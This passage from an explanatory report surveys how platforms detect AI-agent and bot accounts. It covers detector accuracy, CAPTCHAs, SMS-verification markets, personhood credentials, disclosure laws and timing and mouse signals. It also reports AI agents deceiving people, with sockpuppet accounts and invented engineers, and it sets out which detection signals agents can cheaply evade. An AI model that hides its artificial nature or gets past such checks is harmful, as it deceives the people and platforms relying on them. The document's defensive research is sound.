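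Cresci and colleagues accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their definition of a bot from case to case and of assuming that suspended accounts were human. They also noted that the 109 accounts were only 0.04% of those flagged. That last objection is weak, because a sample of 109 is enough to show that most flags were wrong. But it is too small to support Gallwitz and Kreil's further claim that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the followers was zero. Even with no bots in the sample, up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, could be bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not check the accounts that Botometer had not flagged.

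Their method also assumes that an expert can recognise a bot by reading its posts. That was reasonable for Twitter in 2019, but Yang and Menczer, labelling accounts four years later, warned that human-like text from language models had made it difficult to identify bots definitively.

Botometer's developers had earlier suggested that some of the politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test did use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off and found only one who did, a woman whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter. They also complained that scores drifted. Over three months of daily measurements, 27% of their newly collected bots were above the cut-off on some days and below it on others. A later version of Botometer fixed some of these problems.

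The two sides of the argument largely agree on what users should do. Cresci and colleagues recommend always checking a sample of a detector's results by hand. *Social Bots*, a guide by Botometer's developers, goes further and advises researchers who study unfamiliar kinds of account to label a new set of those accounts and train a new classifier on it.

### Tests on accounts run by language models

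Language models have widened the gap between detectors' results on familiar and unfamiliar data. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested two existing classifiers of AI-written text that had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.999 on the kind of data used to train them. On single posts from Fox8-23, a dataset neither had seen, the AUCs fell to 0.58 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

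Trokhymovych and colleagues got better results by training on more realistic imitations. They had language models analyze real Reddit and Telegram users and write replies in their place. A classifier trained on these replies had an AUC of 0.97 on held-out examples and 0.71 on single posts from Fox8-23. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts combines many weak clues, and with this method their best model reached 0.99. It still reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account.

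This helps with detecting accounts that post a lot, but much less with an account like lbrandt-dev, which joined a single discussion to vouch for another account. Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that the fox8 bots were relatively easy to spot and used 2023 technology. They found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect, and they advise against banning accounts automatically based on their classifier.

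A detector that works well on one set of language-model bots may do poorly on another. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) tested an existing detector, LMBot, which was 90% accurate on one such set, Fox8-23, but only 49% accurate on another, BotSim-24.

A detector can ignore an account's text and use its history, which a language model cannot rewrite. *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models* (Katyal, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.977 for this approach on 2,432 Twitter accounts, against 0.830 for a detector that used only text. Altering the bots' tweets to look more human weakened the text detector. The history detector's performance was essentially unchanged, which was inevitable because it does not use tweets.

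The 0.977 is suspect for the reason Hays and colleagues gave. In Katyal's data, 46% of the humans had verified accounts but only 1% of the bots did, and verification was one of the features. The bot accounts were also almost three years newer than the human accounts on average. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, so their age would have made them look more human to this detector. Katyal acknowledges that operators can defeat this kind of detector by buying old accounts or building up new ones over time.

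Agents may also learn from being caught. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots' software had learned by trial and error when to post, follow others or stay quiet. It gained reward for spreading opinions and lost it when a detector suspended one of its accounts. The 86 active human participants reported accounts they suspected. They achieved an F1 score of about 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Combining their reports with automated predictions worked better than either alone.

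The experimenters had planted the bots, so they knew which ones the participants had missed. But bots made up 26% of all accounts, far more than the 0.1% in the platform example. The same people would probably have much lower precision on a real platform, where there are many more genuine accounts per bot to suspect by mistake.

### What outside researchers can no longer check

Much of this research depended on platforms letting outsiders collect data in bulk. In 2019 Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could score thousands of Twitter accounts every day for three months. In 2023 Yang and Menczer could still search past tweets and download lists of followers, which showed them that the fox8 accounts followed one another in a dense cluster. Trokhymovych and colleagues write that platforms now make it difficult to get account data beyond the posts themselves. They used only text, from Reddit comments written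 in 2018 or earlier and Telegram chats that they exported by hand.

Researchers are therefore testing new detectors on old accounts. In the 2026 papers, the main test on real language-model bots still uses a botnet from early 2023, and Katyal's accounts are older than that. The advice to label a fresh batch of accounts is hard to follow without a way to collect them. Platforms can collect them, but Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misstate how many bots they host.

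## Checking accounts at registration and asking for proof of personhood

Some registration checks are meant to keep software out, and others to stop one operator from opening hundreds of accounts. Only a check of identity documents is meant to establish that the stated identity is true.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as copying distorted letters or dragging a jigsaw piece into place. Passing it proves only that someone or something solved the puzzle. It takes most honest users a few seconds, but people with poor eyesight may be unable to register.

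Agents were still bad at the newer CAPTCHA puzzles in May 2025, when *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of them and every agent scored well below that. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in *HLL*. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 74%. Opus 4.6's score fell to 79% when there was distracting content around the puzzle. Five of the puzzles also had harder versions, and it solved 62% of those.

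Agents did much worse when the test also recorded their clicks and drags and rejected correct answers if the movements did not fit the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle with this check, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 45%. A site can therefore learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from the answer. But stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark does not reproduce everything commercial bot detection does.

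An attacker does not need a high success rate. An agent that solves 45% of puzzles would get through 83% of the time if allowed three independent attempts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) also notes that bots already send CAPTCHAs to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes puzzles that people can solve by intuition but that draw agents into long, expensive planning. These might hold agents back for a while, but they would not stop the paid solvers.

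### Phone numbers and the price of an account

Confirming an email address proves that someone controls an inbox. Honest users and agents can both do this with almost no effort or expense. Phone verification, in which the platform texts a code to a phone number, is somewhat stronger because numbers cost money. It requires honest users to have a phone and share a number that companies can use to track them across services.

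Vendors sell a way round this check: they use banks of SIM cards to receive the text message for the customer, then pass on the code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the research paper behind it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and build the index from four of those at a time, keeping the rest in reserve.

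The table gives average prices for one SMS verification between July 2024 and July 2025.

| By country | Price | By platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

These prices are for a code, which does not always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they belong to a business provider, and many platforms block them. A number from a physical SIM is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. Even if a buyer had to pay for every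 failed code, a 21% success rate would raise the average American price only from $0.26 to about $1.24 per working account.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. At the average prices, verification codes for 1,000 accounts would cost $260 in the United States and $4,930 in Japan. This suggests that governments can make mass campaigns more expensive by regulating SIM cards. But on Facebook, for example, an account registered with a cheap foreign number can post about any country's politics, and few readers will notice that the number is foreign.

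WhatsApp and Telegram are different because users can see the country code of an account's phone number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the country concerned rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations probably caused the increases. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but the buyers can't be identified from prices.

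Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications but kept selling numbers from other countries. The Russian price in the table is therefore out of date.

These checks do little to stop targeted deception. The agent in the AISI incident used two GitHub accounts to stage its public argument, and two codes would cost less than $10 even at the Japanese price. Charging for accounts has the same weakness. Elon Musk gave bots as one reason for introducing a paid subscription on Twitter, now X. But a fee that would ruin a spammer with 10,000 accounts is trivial to someone who expects to take a victim's savings.

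### Network addresses and devices

A platform can also check the connection and the device. The IP address may belong to a data centre, or to a network from which a hundred other accounts registered that morning. The browser may report a combination of settings that ordinary browsers do not have. These checks provide evidence about the equipment but little about the person using it. Honest users usually don't notice them, but someone who shares an address with an abuser or uses a privacy service can be blocked because of a stranger's behaviour.

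Adler and colleagues found that operators often evade these restrictions, at least for a while, by changing IP addresses and disguising browsers. The vendors in the Cambridge study also route their customers' traffic through mobile networks, where blocking one IP address may also block many real people. A simpler way for an agent to avoid looking unusual is to use an ordinary browser on its owner's home computer.

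These signals are more useful for connecting accounts than for judging a single account. For example, they can show that a new account comes from the same device as one the platform suspended the day before. Some platforms also ban an address after a failed registration, which is one reason low-quality phone numbers cost the buyer more than they save.

### Account age and the trade in old accounts

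Many sites trust older accounts more. An account's age proves that it existed on a certain date, and perhaps that nobody has caught it breaking the rules since. A software project that accepted contributions only from accounts at least a year old would turn away students making a first contribution from a new account. An operator as patient as the one behind Jia Tan would wait out the year. Waiting also takes little effort for an agent, which can keep many accounts mildly active at once.

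An operator can save time by buying an old account. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that offered new accounts, accounts with 1,000 followers and accounts that had already passed China's real-name check. Another shop marketed its Google advertising accounts as trusted. The buyer benefits from every check the seller passed, because the platform has already made those checks and has no reason to repeat them when the seller hands over the password.

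Rented accounts are harder to deal with because the original owner can still supply another code or selfie if the platform asks for one. A hijacked account has a different advantage for the attacker, since its registration, name, photographs and friends are all genuine. However, the thief is impersonating the owner, who may notice and complain.

Platforms can respond by repeating the check when an account is used on a new device, becomes active after a long gap or is used for something risky. This catches some people who have bought or stolen accounts, but it also annoys legitimate users who have bought a new phone. It will not catch someone who rents an account if the owner helps them pass the check.

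### Identity documents

In the strictest common check, users submit a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to match. When it works, it links the account to a real person whom the platform or the police can find. But honest users must give a company sensitive records that thieves may steal, and the roughly 850 million people without official identification cannot complete the check. People with good reasons for using a pseudonym may choose not to sign up.

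A photograph of a document is much weaker evidence than the document itself. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a matching licence, and that criminals could buy pictures of real people holding their passports. More expensive services check American licences against official records, but in 2024 they did not compare the face with the photograph on file. Image generation has improved since then, so a platform that relies on uploaded pictures should not treat them as proof that a person was present. Even a perfect document check does not prevent the verified person from handing the account to an agent afterwards.

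### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. It need not reveal the person's identity. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to trace its use from one site to another, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

Each applicant enrols once. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before, using evidence that depends on something done offline. The offline step may have happened earlier, such as an in-person process the applicant went through to get a passport. In one common design, the applicant's phone then stores a secret number, *k*, that the issuer has certified without seeing.

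When she joins a site called *s*, her phone computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(*k*, *s*)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym came from a certified secret but doesn't reveal the secret. If she tries to join again, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the site can refuse her. She has a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can match them without *k*.

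The approach depends on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, which Adler and colleagues judged to be the case in 2024. Issuers would have to keep checking that the cryptography is secure and replace algorithms as attacks improve.

Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers to a single one, so that no institution decides who counts as a person. Each person could then hold several credentials. If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts there. This limit would severely hamper a campaign that needs thousands of accounts, but a person could still use a second account as a sockpuppet to vouch for the first.

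Credentials would make suspensions last, though. If GitHub had required one in the AISI incident, an agent without a cooperating person could not have opened any accounts, and an agent using one person's credential would have reached the account limit instead of registering again. A credential does not show that its holder is honest, uses their real name or writes their own messages. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating profile and then let an agent run a scam from it, but they argue that one such profile does less damage than hundreds.

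### Credentials in use in 2026

The most prominent system is World, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not enrolled before, then issues a World ID. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. People on a call can use it to show that they are not deepfakes, and World offers to install Orbs in clients' offices.

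World is also moving into banking. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that combine credentials, AI agent verification and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. In September, World released an open-source toolkit for building zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) lists age checks among the toolkit's intended uses.

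In 2024 Adler and colleagues pointed to two related government projects, British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's planned digital wallets. Platforms' own schemes have tended to rely on weaker evidence. X, for instance, required a unique phone number from contributors to Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts, to keep out sockpuppets. It has also begun showing an account's country of origin, but many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell ways around such labels.

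### Objections to personhood credentials

**People can sell or lend their credentials.** Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, wherever a site lets one credential open unlimited accounts. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential and making credentials expire unless the holder verifies again. A seller then has few accounts to sell, and may lose her own access if the buyer misbehaves. This should raise the price of an account well above the few cents that a text message costs. These measures seem less effective against lending, because a paid lender will renew the credential when asked. Criminals who control people also control their credentials, so the Myanmar scam division that Gressel and colleagues described could supply hundreds.

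**Personhood credentials can exclude people.** Refugees, people without identity documents and people who struggle with technology may find enrolment difficult. Adler and colleagues estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and hope that issuers that enrol people in other ways could reach some of them. They also suggest keeping credentials optional and using them only for extra features.

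Proof-of-personhood credentials may be hard to keep optional. Adler and colleagues see it as an advantage that an AI agent without a credential would look suspicious, since trustworthy owners would have good reason to verify their agents. The same reasoning applies to people. Once most honest users have a credential, readers may discount anyone without one, and the paper lists this among the risks to free expression.

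**Personhood credentials can help surveillance.** The cryptography prevents sites from matching credentials, but not from matching IP addresses, browser settings or email addresses. A dishonest site could also pretend that a credential needs renewing and ask for a picture of a passport. Enrolment adds another risk if the issuer keeps the data it collects. Some governments have restricted World's data collection and later lifted some of the restrictions. Open code and outside audits can reassure users about what an issuer stores, but they do less to help an employee whose boss has put an Orb in the office and expects her to use it.

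**Issuers gain power.** An issuer could refuse dissidents or create false credentials for its own use. Having many issuers limits the harm any one can do by excluding people, but each additional issuer a site accepts could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues warned that cryptocurrency tokens could financially entangle issuers with credential holders. World also has financial ties to its customers. Torpey reports that Pantera Capital, an early partner for the Zoom product, led a $52.5 million purchase of World's token in July 2026, and that the crypto arm of Bain Capital, another partner, took part. Because both firms invested in the token, their decision to try the product is weak evidence that it works.

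Someone who lets an agent sell her old furniture deceives no one if the agent is open about what it is, but a site that demanded proof of a human at every step would shut her out. Adler and colleagues propose that she use her credential to vouch for the agent, so that the site knows a real person is behind it and can suspend her if she ignores the harm it does. This would expose agents that claim to act for customers who do not exist. It would help less with MJ Rathbun, whose operator, if he is telling the truth, was a real person who had left the agent unsupervised. On sites that forbid delegation, an owner could pass the check herself and then hand the account to an agent, which only the account's later behaviour could reveal.

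### Agents that identify themselves

Websites have long identified bots by the names they send with their requests, but any program can send a false name. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's developer publishes a public key and signs the agent's web requests with the matching private key. The site can then use the public key to confirm that a request came from that developer's service. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

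The signature identifies the service that sent the request but does not verify what the agent writes, so a signed agent can still enter a false name in a registration form. A missing signature does little to distinguish people from agents, because people do not sign their requests, and neither does an agent that someone runs on a home computer with a downloadable model.

An agent identifier would add information about the particular agent and whoever is responsible for it, so that a stranger could find out whom to complain to or sue. A personhood credential alone could not provide this, because it is designed to conceal its owner's name. Adler and colleagues therefore thought a fuller system for verifying agents and their owners would be necessary, and compared it to HTTPS, the protocol that lets browsers check which website they have reached.

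### Laws that require disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers are roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents, which should disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the provider cannot predict whom an agent will meet, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The guidelines' examples include social media bots and coding agents.

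Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the content they generate, but the requirement to tell people they were talking to AI had no grace period. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

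Several kinds of fabricated account fall outside these rules or at their edge. The duty does not cover people who write messages with AI's help but send them themselves, as most of the scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues did. It does cover open-source systems, and an operator who builds an agent for his own use may count as its provider, but the authorities would have to find him before they could enforce the duty.

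Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to label it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a deepfake can depict someone who does not exist but plausibly could. A realistic profile photograph of an invented engineer could therefore need a label. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, even when they share deepfakes on social media. The exemption does not cover activities that bring in regular earnings, so a professional scammer could not rely on it.

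California's older and narrower bot law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or substantially all automated, so an account that a person and an agent share might not qualify. As enacted, the law would also probably not have covered an agent that invented engineers to get code approved, because the maintainer was neither buying anything nor voting.

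### What labels can achieve

Deceptive operators will not label their agents even if a rule requires it, so the absence of a label will never prove that an account is human.

Labels can still make the search easier by removing honest agents from it. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which honest agents run 50,000 and deceptive agents run 1,000. An automation detector flags 95% of all agents and 1% of humans. Without labels, it flags 950 deceptive agents, 47,500 honest ones and 9,490 humans, so about 1.6% of flagged accounts are deceptive agents. If every honest agent has a label that the platform can verify, and the platform excludes those accounts, that share rises to about 9%. If only half of the honest agents have such labels, it is under 3%. Most of the benefit comes when labelling is close to universal, which is a reason to make it the default in the software instead of leaving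 it to each user.

Building agents to identify themselves by default could also prevent some deception that operators don't intend. An operator may simply never think about disclosure, but the agent would still identify itself unless it departed from its instructions. If an operator deliberately removes the label, investigators can look for that specific act, which is easier to prove than a general intention to mislead.

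## Looking for automation in the timing and pattern of activity

An AI agent's activity leaves a record even if its operator does not label the agent as AI. The platform can log the time and type of every action, and outsiders can at least see when an account posts in public. Researchers search these records for behaviour that a person could not keep up or would be unlikely to choose.

### From a log of actions to evidence

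The simplest measurement is the posting rate, and an extreme rate alone can prove automation. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found an account on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that had left 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically 2.2 seconds apart, which is faster than anyone can type. Most accounts post at a rate a person could manage, so researchers also look at the hours when an account is active, its mix of posts, replies and shares, and whether it reacts when people answer it.

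The gaps between actions hold information that the rate misses. A common way to summarise them is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Here it is for two accounts that have each posted six times:

| | Regular account | Bursty account |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in minutes | 29, 31, 30, 28, 32 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 140 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 55 |
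| Coefficient of variation | 0.05 | 1.8 |

Both accounts post every 30 minutes on average, but only the first appears to post on a timer. When events happen at random at a constant average rate, the gaps between them have a coefficient of variation of about 1. People tend to post in bursts separated by work and sleep, which raises their coefficient.

### Digital DNA

In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) used only the order of an account's actions, not their timing. They wrote each Twitter account's history as a string of letters, which they called digital DNA, with A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Then they looked for the longest unbroken run of letters that accounts had in common. The strings ACTTAC and TTACA, for example, share TTAC.

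For every number *k*, the method finds the longest string that at least *k* accounts share. This length falls quickly as *k* grows among genuine users, because few people follow the same pattern of activity for long, but it stays high among bots from the same campaign until *k* is close to the size of the whole group. In a mixture of bots and people, the length therefore drops steeply at some point, and the method can separate the bots from the people at that drop without labelled examples.

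Cresci and colleagues tested it on two campaigns. In the first, a marketing firm hired by a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election used almost 1,000 automated accounts, with stolen photographs and thousands of followers, to retweet him within minutes. In the second, bots advertised products on Amazon. The researchers mixed each set of bots with about the same number of accounts whose owners they had verified as human by asking them questions. The method found 97% of the 991 election bots with 98% precision, and 86% of the 464 Amazon bots with no false alarms. An older classifier that judged accounts one at a time found only 17% of the election bots and 41% of the Amazon bots.

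Those were favourable conditions, since half the accounts in each test were bots. When the researchers reduced the share of bots to between 1% and 10%, the method did worse as bots became rarer.

The method also depends on bots in the same campaign behaving alike for long stretches. An AI agent can choose its next action after reading what others have written, so two agents with identical instructions may not produce the same string. They might still share habits if they follow the same checklist on every run, as many agents on Moltbook do. An agent working alone would have no other account to match.

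### Inferring an account's incentives

Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the Internet Research Agency's accounts, which people ran by hand. Grouping Twitter accounts by their sequences of actions did not separate out the trolls, which appeared in all five groups. The researchers then tried to infer the goals that would explain each account's behavior.

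In reinforcement learning, software learns how to act from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and estimates the rewards that would explain it. Luceri and colleagues divided each account's history into steps. At each step, other users had just retweeted the account, had replied to or mentioned it, or had not engaged with it. The account then tweeted, retweeted, replied or stayed silent. The researchers estimated a reward for each of the 12 combinations of situation and action, and gave these 12 numbers to an ordinary classifier.

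The test covered 342 of the agency's accounts and 1,981 other users who had tweeted about the 2016 American election. The classifier caught 79.5% of the trolls and had an AUC of 0.89. Trolls were more likely than other users to post new material regardless of the response they got, while other users seemed to care more about being retweeted.

The classifier flagged almost 17% of the genuine users, although Luceri and colleagues describe it as conservative. If one account in 1,000 were a troll, only about one flag in 210 would be correct. The data came from a single political event.

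They expected that trolls who tried to behave more like other users would become less effective at disrupting discussion. An agent sent to win someone's trust doesn't face this trade-off, because its task is to respond to that person.

Agents, like trolls, can also ignore the discussions they start. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts on Moltbook and found that 91.4% of the agents that wrote posts never returned to the discussions below them. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. But the paper traced much of the agents' behaviour to the site's instruction files. Agents ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became a step in their checklist. An operator who wants an agent to answer every reply may therefore only need to add that step to its checklist.

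### Influence accounts that post less and appear to sleep

Some operators already seem to be adapting to detectors that look for high posting rates and round-the-clock activity. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the company Two Six Technologies, examined covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts on each side, with no major increase over the period, but the total number of posts halved. The accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep.

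The company thinks operators are using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median pro-Russian account went from using two languages to six. Original writing was concentrated in about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers. In 2026, 72% of posts from these accounts contained original content, compared with 10% across all the accounts. These two percentages compare groups of accounts, so they do not show that original content became more common over time.

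Two Six Technologies reports average precision of 86% and recall of 83% for its models, and offers the full report, with more detail on its methods, on request. Its explanation for the change is plausible, but X might also have removed the most prolific accounts. The study counted accounts that posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. An account that began hiding both would drop out of the data, so the study may have missed the most successful imitators.

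### Posting schedules on Moltbook

Researchers could study the timing of agents' activity on Moltbook, where most accounts belonged to agents. Many of these agents used OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals in a cycle called a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent reads its instructions, checks the site and may post.

Li used this cycle to look for people prompting the agents. He reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had intervals with a coefficient of variation below 0.5, which he took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had one above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence.

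The second inference fails if agents sometimes wake up and post nothing. Suppose an agent wakes exactly on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time. The average gap between its posts is 1/*p* wake-ups, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at one in four wake-ups scores 0.87, even without human intervention. It would have to post at more than three in four to score below 0.5. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular timing, including replies triggered by a mention, retries after the site refuses a request, and laptop shutdowns. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular posting in 99 of the 100 most active long-lived agents.

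Li's main check on his method was a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. He writes that accounts with irregular timing came back first, and takes this as confirmation. Elsewhere he explains a surge of accounts with regular timing by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did. These two claims contradict each other, so the shutdown does little to validate his categories.

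Regular timing is better evidence. As *Autoreflection* points out, a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. An analyst can also check whether the gaps between posts are multiples of a fixed interval, which would reveal an agent that runs on a schedule but skips some of its turns. Moltbook itself has even better data, because agents that follow its standard instructions fetch a file from its server at each heartbeat, whether or not they post.

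The interval is only a setting, however. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give a default of 30 minutes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment whose agents were woken every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each in a week. Some failed sessions were restarted by hand, so even a scheduled experiment did not run perfectly on time.

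### Recognising a browsing agent from the page

Besides logging the time of a post, a website can use code on the page to record key presses, scrolling and the path of the mouse. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site to collect this information and had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

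The students moved the mouse continuously and typed at varying speeds, often pressing one key before releasing the last. The agents' pointers jumped straight to what the agents clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and one, Manus, left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. A classifier used these interactions to identify each agent and to distinguish agents from people, with an F1 score of 0.999. It scored 0.82 when it used only browser settings.

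When the researchers tested the classifier on a task it had not been trained on, its score from interactions alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser settings brought it back to at least 0.93. These scores also count cases where the classifier mistook one agent for another, so they do not measure how many people it would wrongly flag. The human data came only from undergraduates, and the agents were not trying to hide.

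Some deployed defences miss even these agents. When Wang and colleagues tried the free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, the tools fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the tools probably blocked it because it identifies itself.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found the useful signal in mouse movement. Many agents control a browser through a program called Playwright, which does not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The researchers also designed several measurements to capture the long pauses and quick bursts of action expected from an agent that stops to think, but they could discard them all without missing an agent.

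Choudhary and colleagues found that detectors trained to sort visitors into humans and bots classified up to 39% of agents as human. When the researchers added a third category for agents, the detectors identified every agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. This result probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did ten other tasks. The result held after the researchers removed measurements tied to typing and scrolling, but different systems recorded the human and agent data, which can affect measurements such as the number of mouse events per second. The researchers also excluded agents that control the mouse through the computer's operating system.

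Response times are more useful for identifying the model behind an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) compared 14 models that controlled a browser through the same software, and found that timing was the strongest clue for telling them apart. Random delays made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed activity restored most of its performance. A classifier trained on the original setup did little better than chance when the models used different control software. The method assumes that the visitor is an agent, so it cannot find agents among people.

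These checks work only if the agent uses the web page. Many sites also let programs post directly, without a browser, which leaves no mouse movements to examine. On GitHub, posting this way would hardly look suspicious, because honest programmers do much of their work from the command line.

### What an agent can fake cheaply

Some signals come from habits that an operator can change quickly, but others come from how the agent runs, and hiding those means running it more slowly, for fewer hours or without convenient software.

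| Signal | Cost of hiding it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps between posts | Almost none | Scheduled news or weather posts |
| Ignoring replies | A change to the instructions | A busy person; an account for announcements |
| Scheduled wake-ups | A change of settings, though the platform may still see regular requests between posts | An app that checks for messages in the background |
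| Replying faster than a person could read | Slower work | Someone pasting a prepared or AI-written answer |
| Working without rest | Fewer active hours for each account | Several people sharing an account |
| Missing mouse movements | Different control software | Someone who navigates by keyboard |

One simple test for automation is whether replies arrive faster than a person could read the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median post on Moltbook received its first comment after 55 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person would need more than four minutes to read a 1,000-word post. One fast reply that addresses particular details of a post might come from someone who skimmed it and pasted a chatbot's answer, but hundreds of such replies would be strong evidence of automation.

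Waiting between posts hurts a mass campaign much more than a targeted one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the most active author on Moltbook had made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every 3.4 minutes around the clock. Resting for eight hours a day would have cut that account's output by a third if it had posted at the same speed the rest of the time. An operator could make up the loss by running 50% more accounts, but would have to register and maintain them. An agent trying to persuade one person loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes before each reply and staying silent at night.

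When a real person asks a browsing agent to book a flight, the mouse pointer will jump too, so a jumping pointer is not evidence of a false identity.

### Why short deceptions leave too little evidence

A sockpuppet that posts once in support of another account has no gaps between posts to measure. If it posts twice, it has only one gap, so the standard deviation and coefficient of variation are both zero, which a careless analyst would mistake for perfect regularity.

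Researchers avoid this by requiring a minimum amount of activity, but that excludes many of the accounts they might want to find. Li's minimum of five posts excluded 82% of the authors on Moltbook. Luceri and colleagues required each account to have made at least ten posts and to have been involved in at least ten posts by others. Of the 1,148 Russian trolls in their data, only 342 met both conditions.

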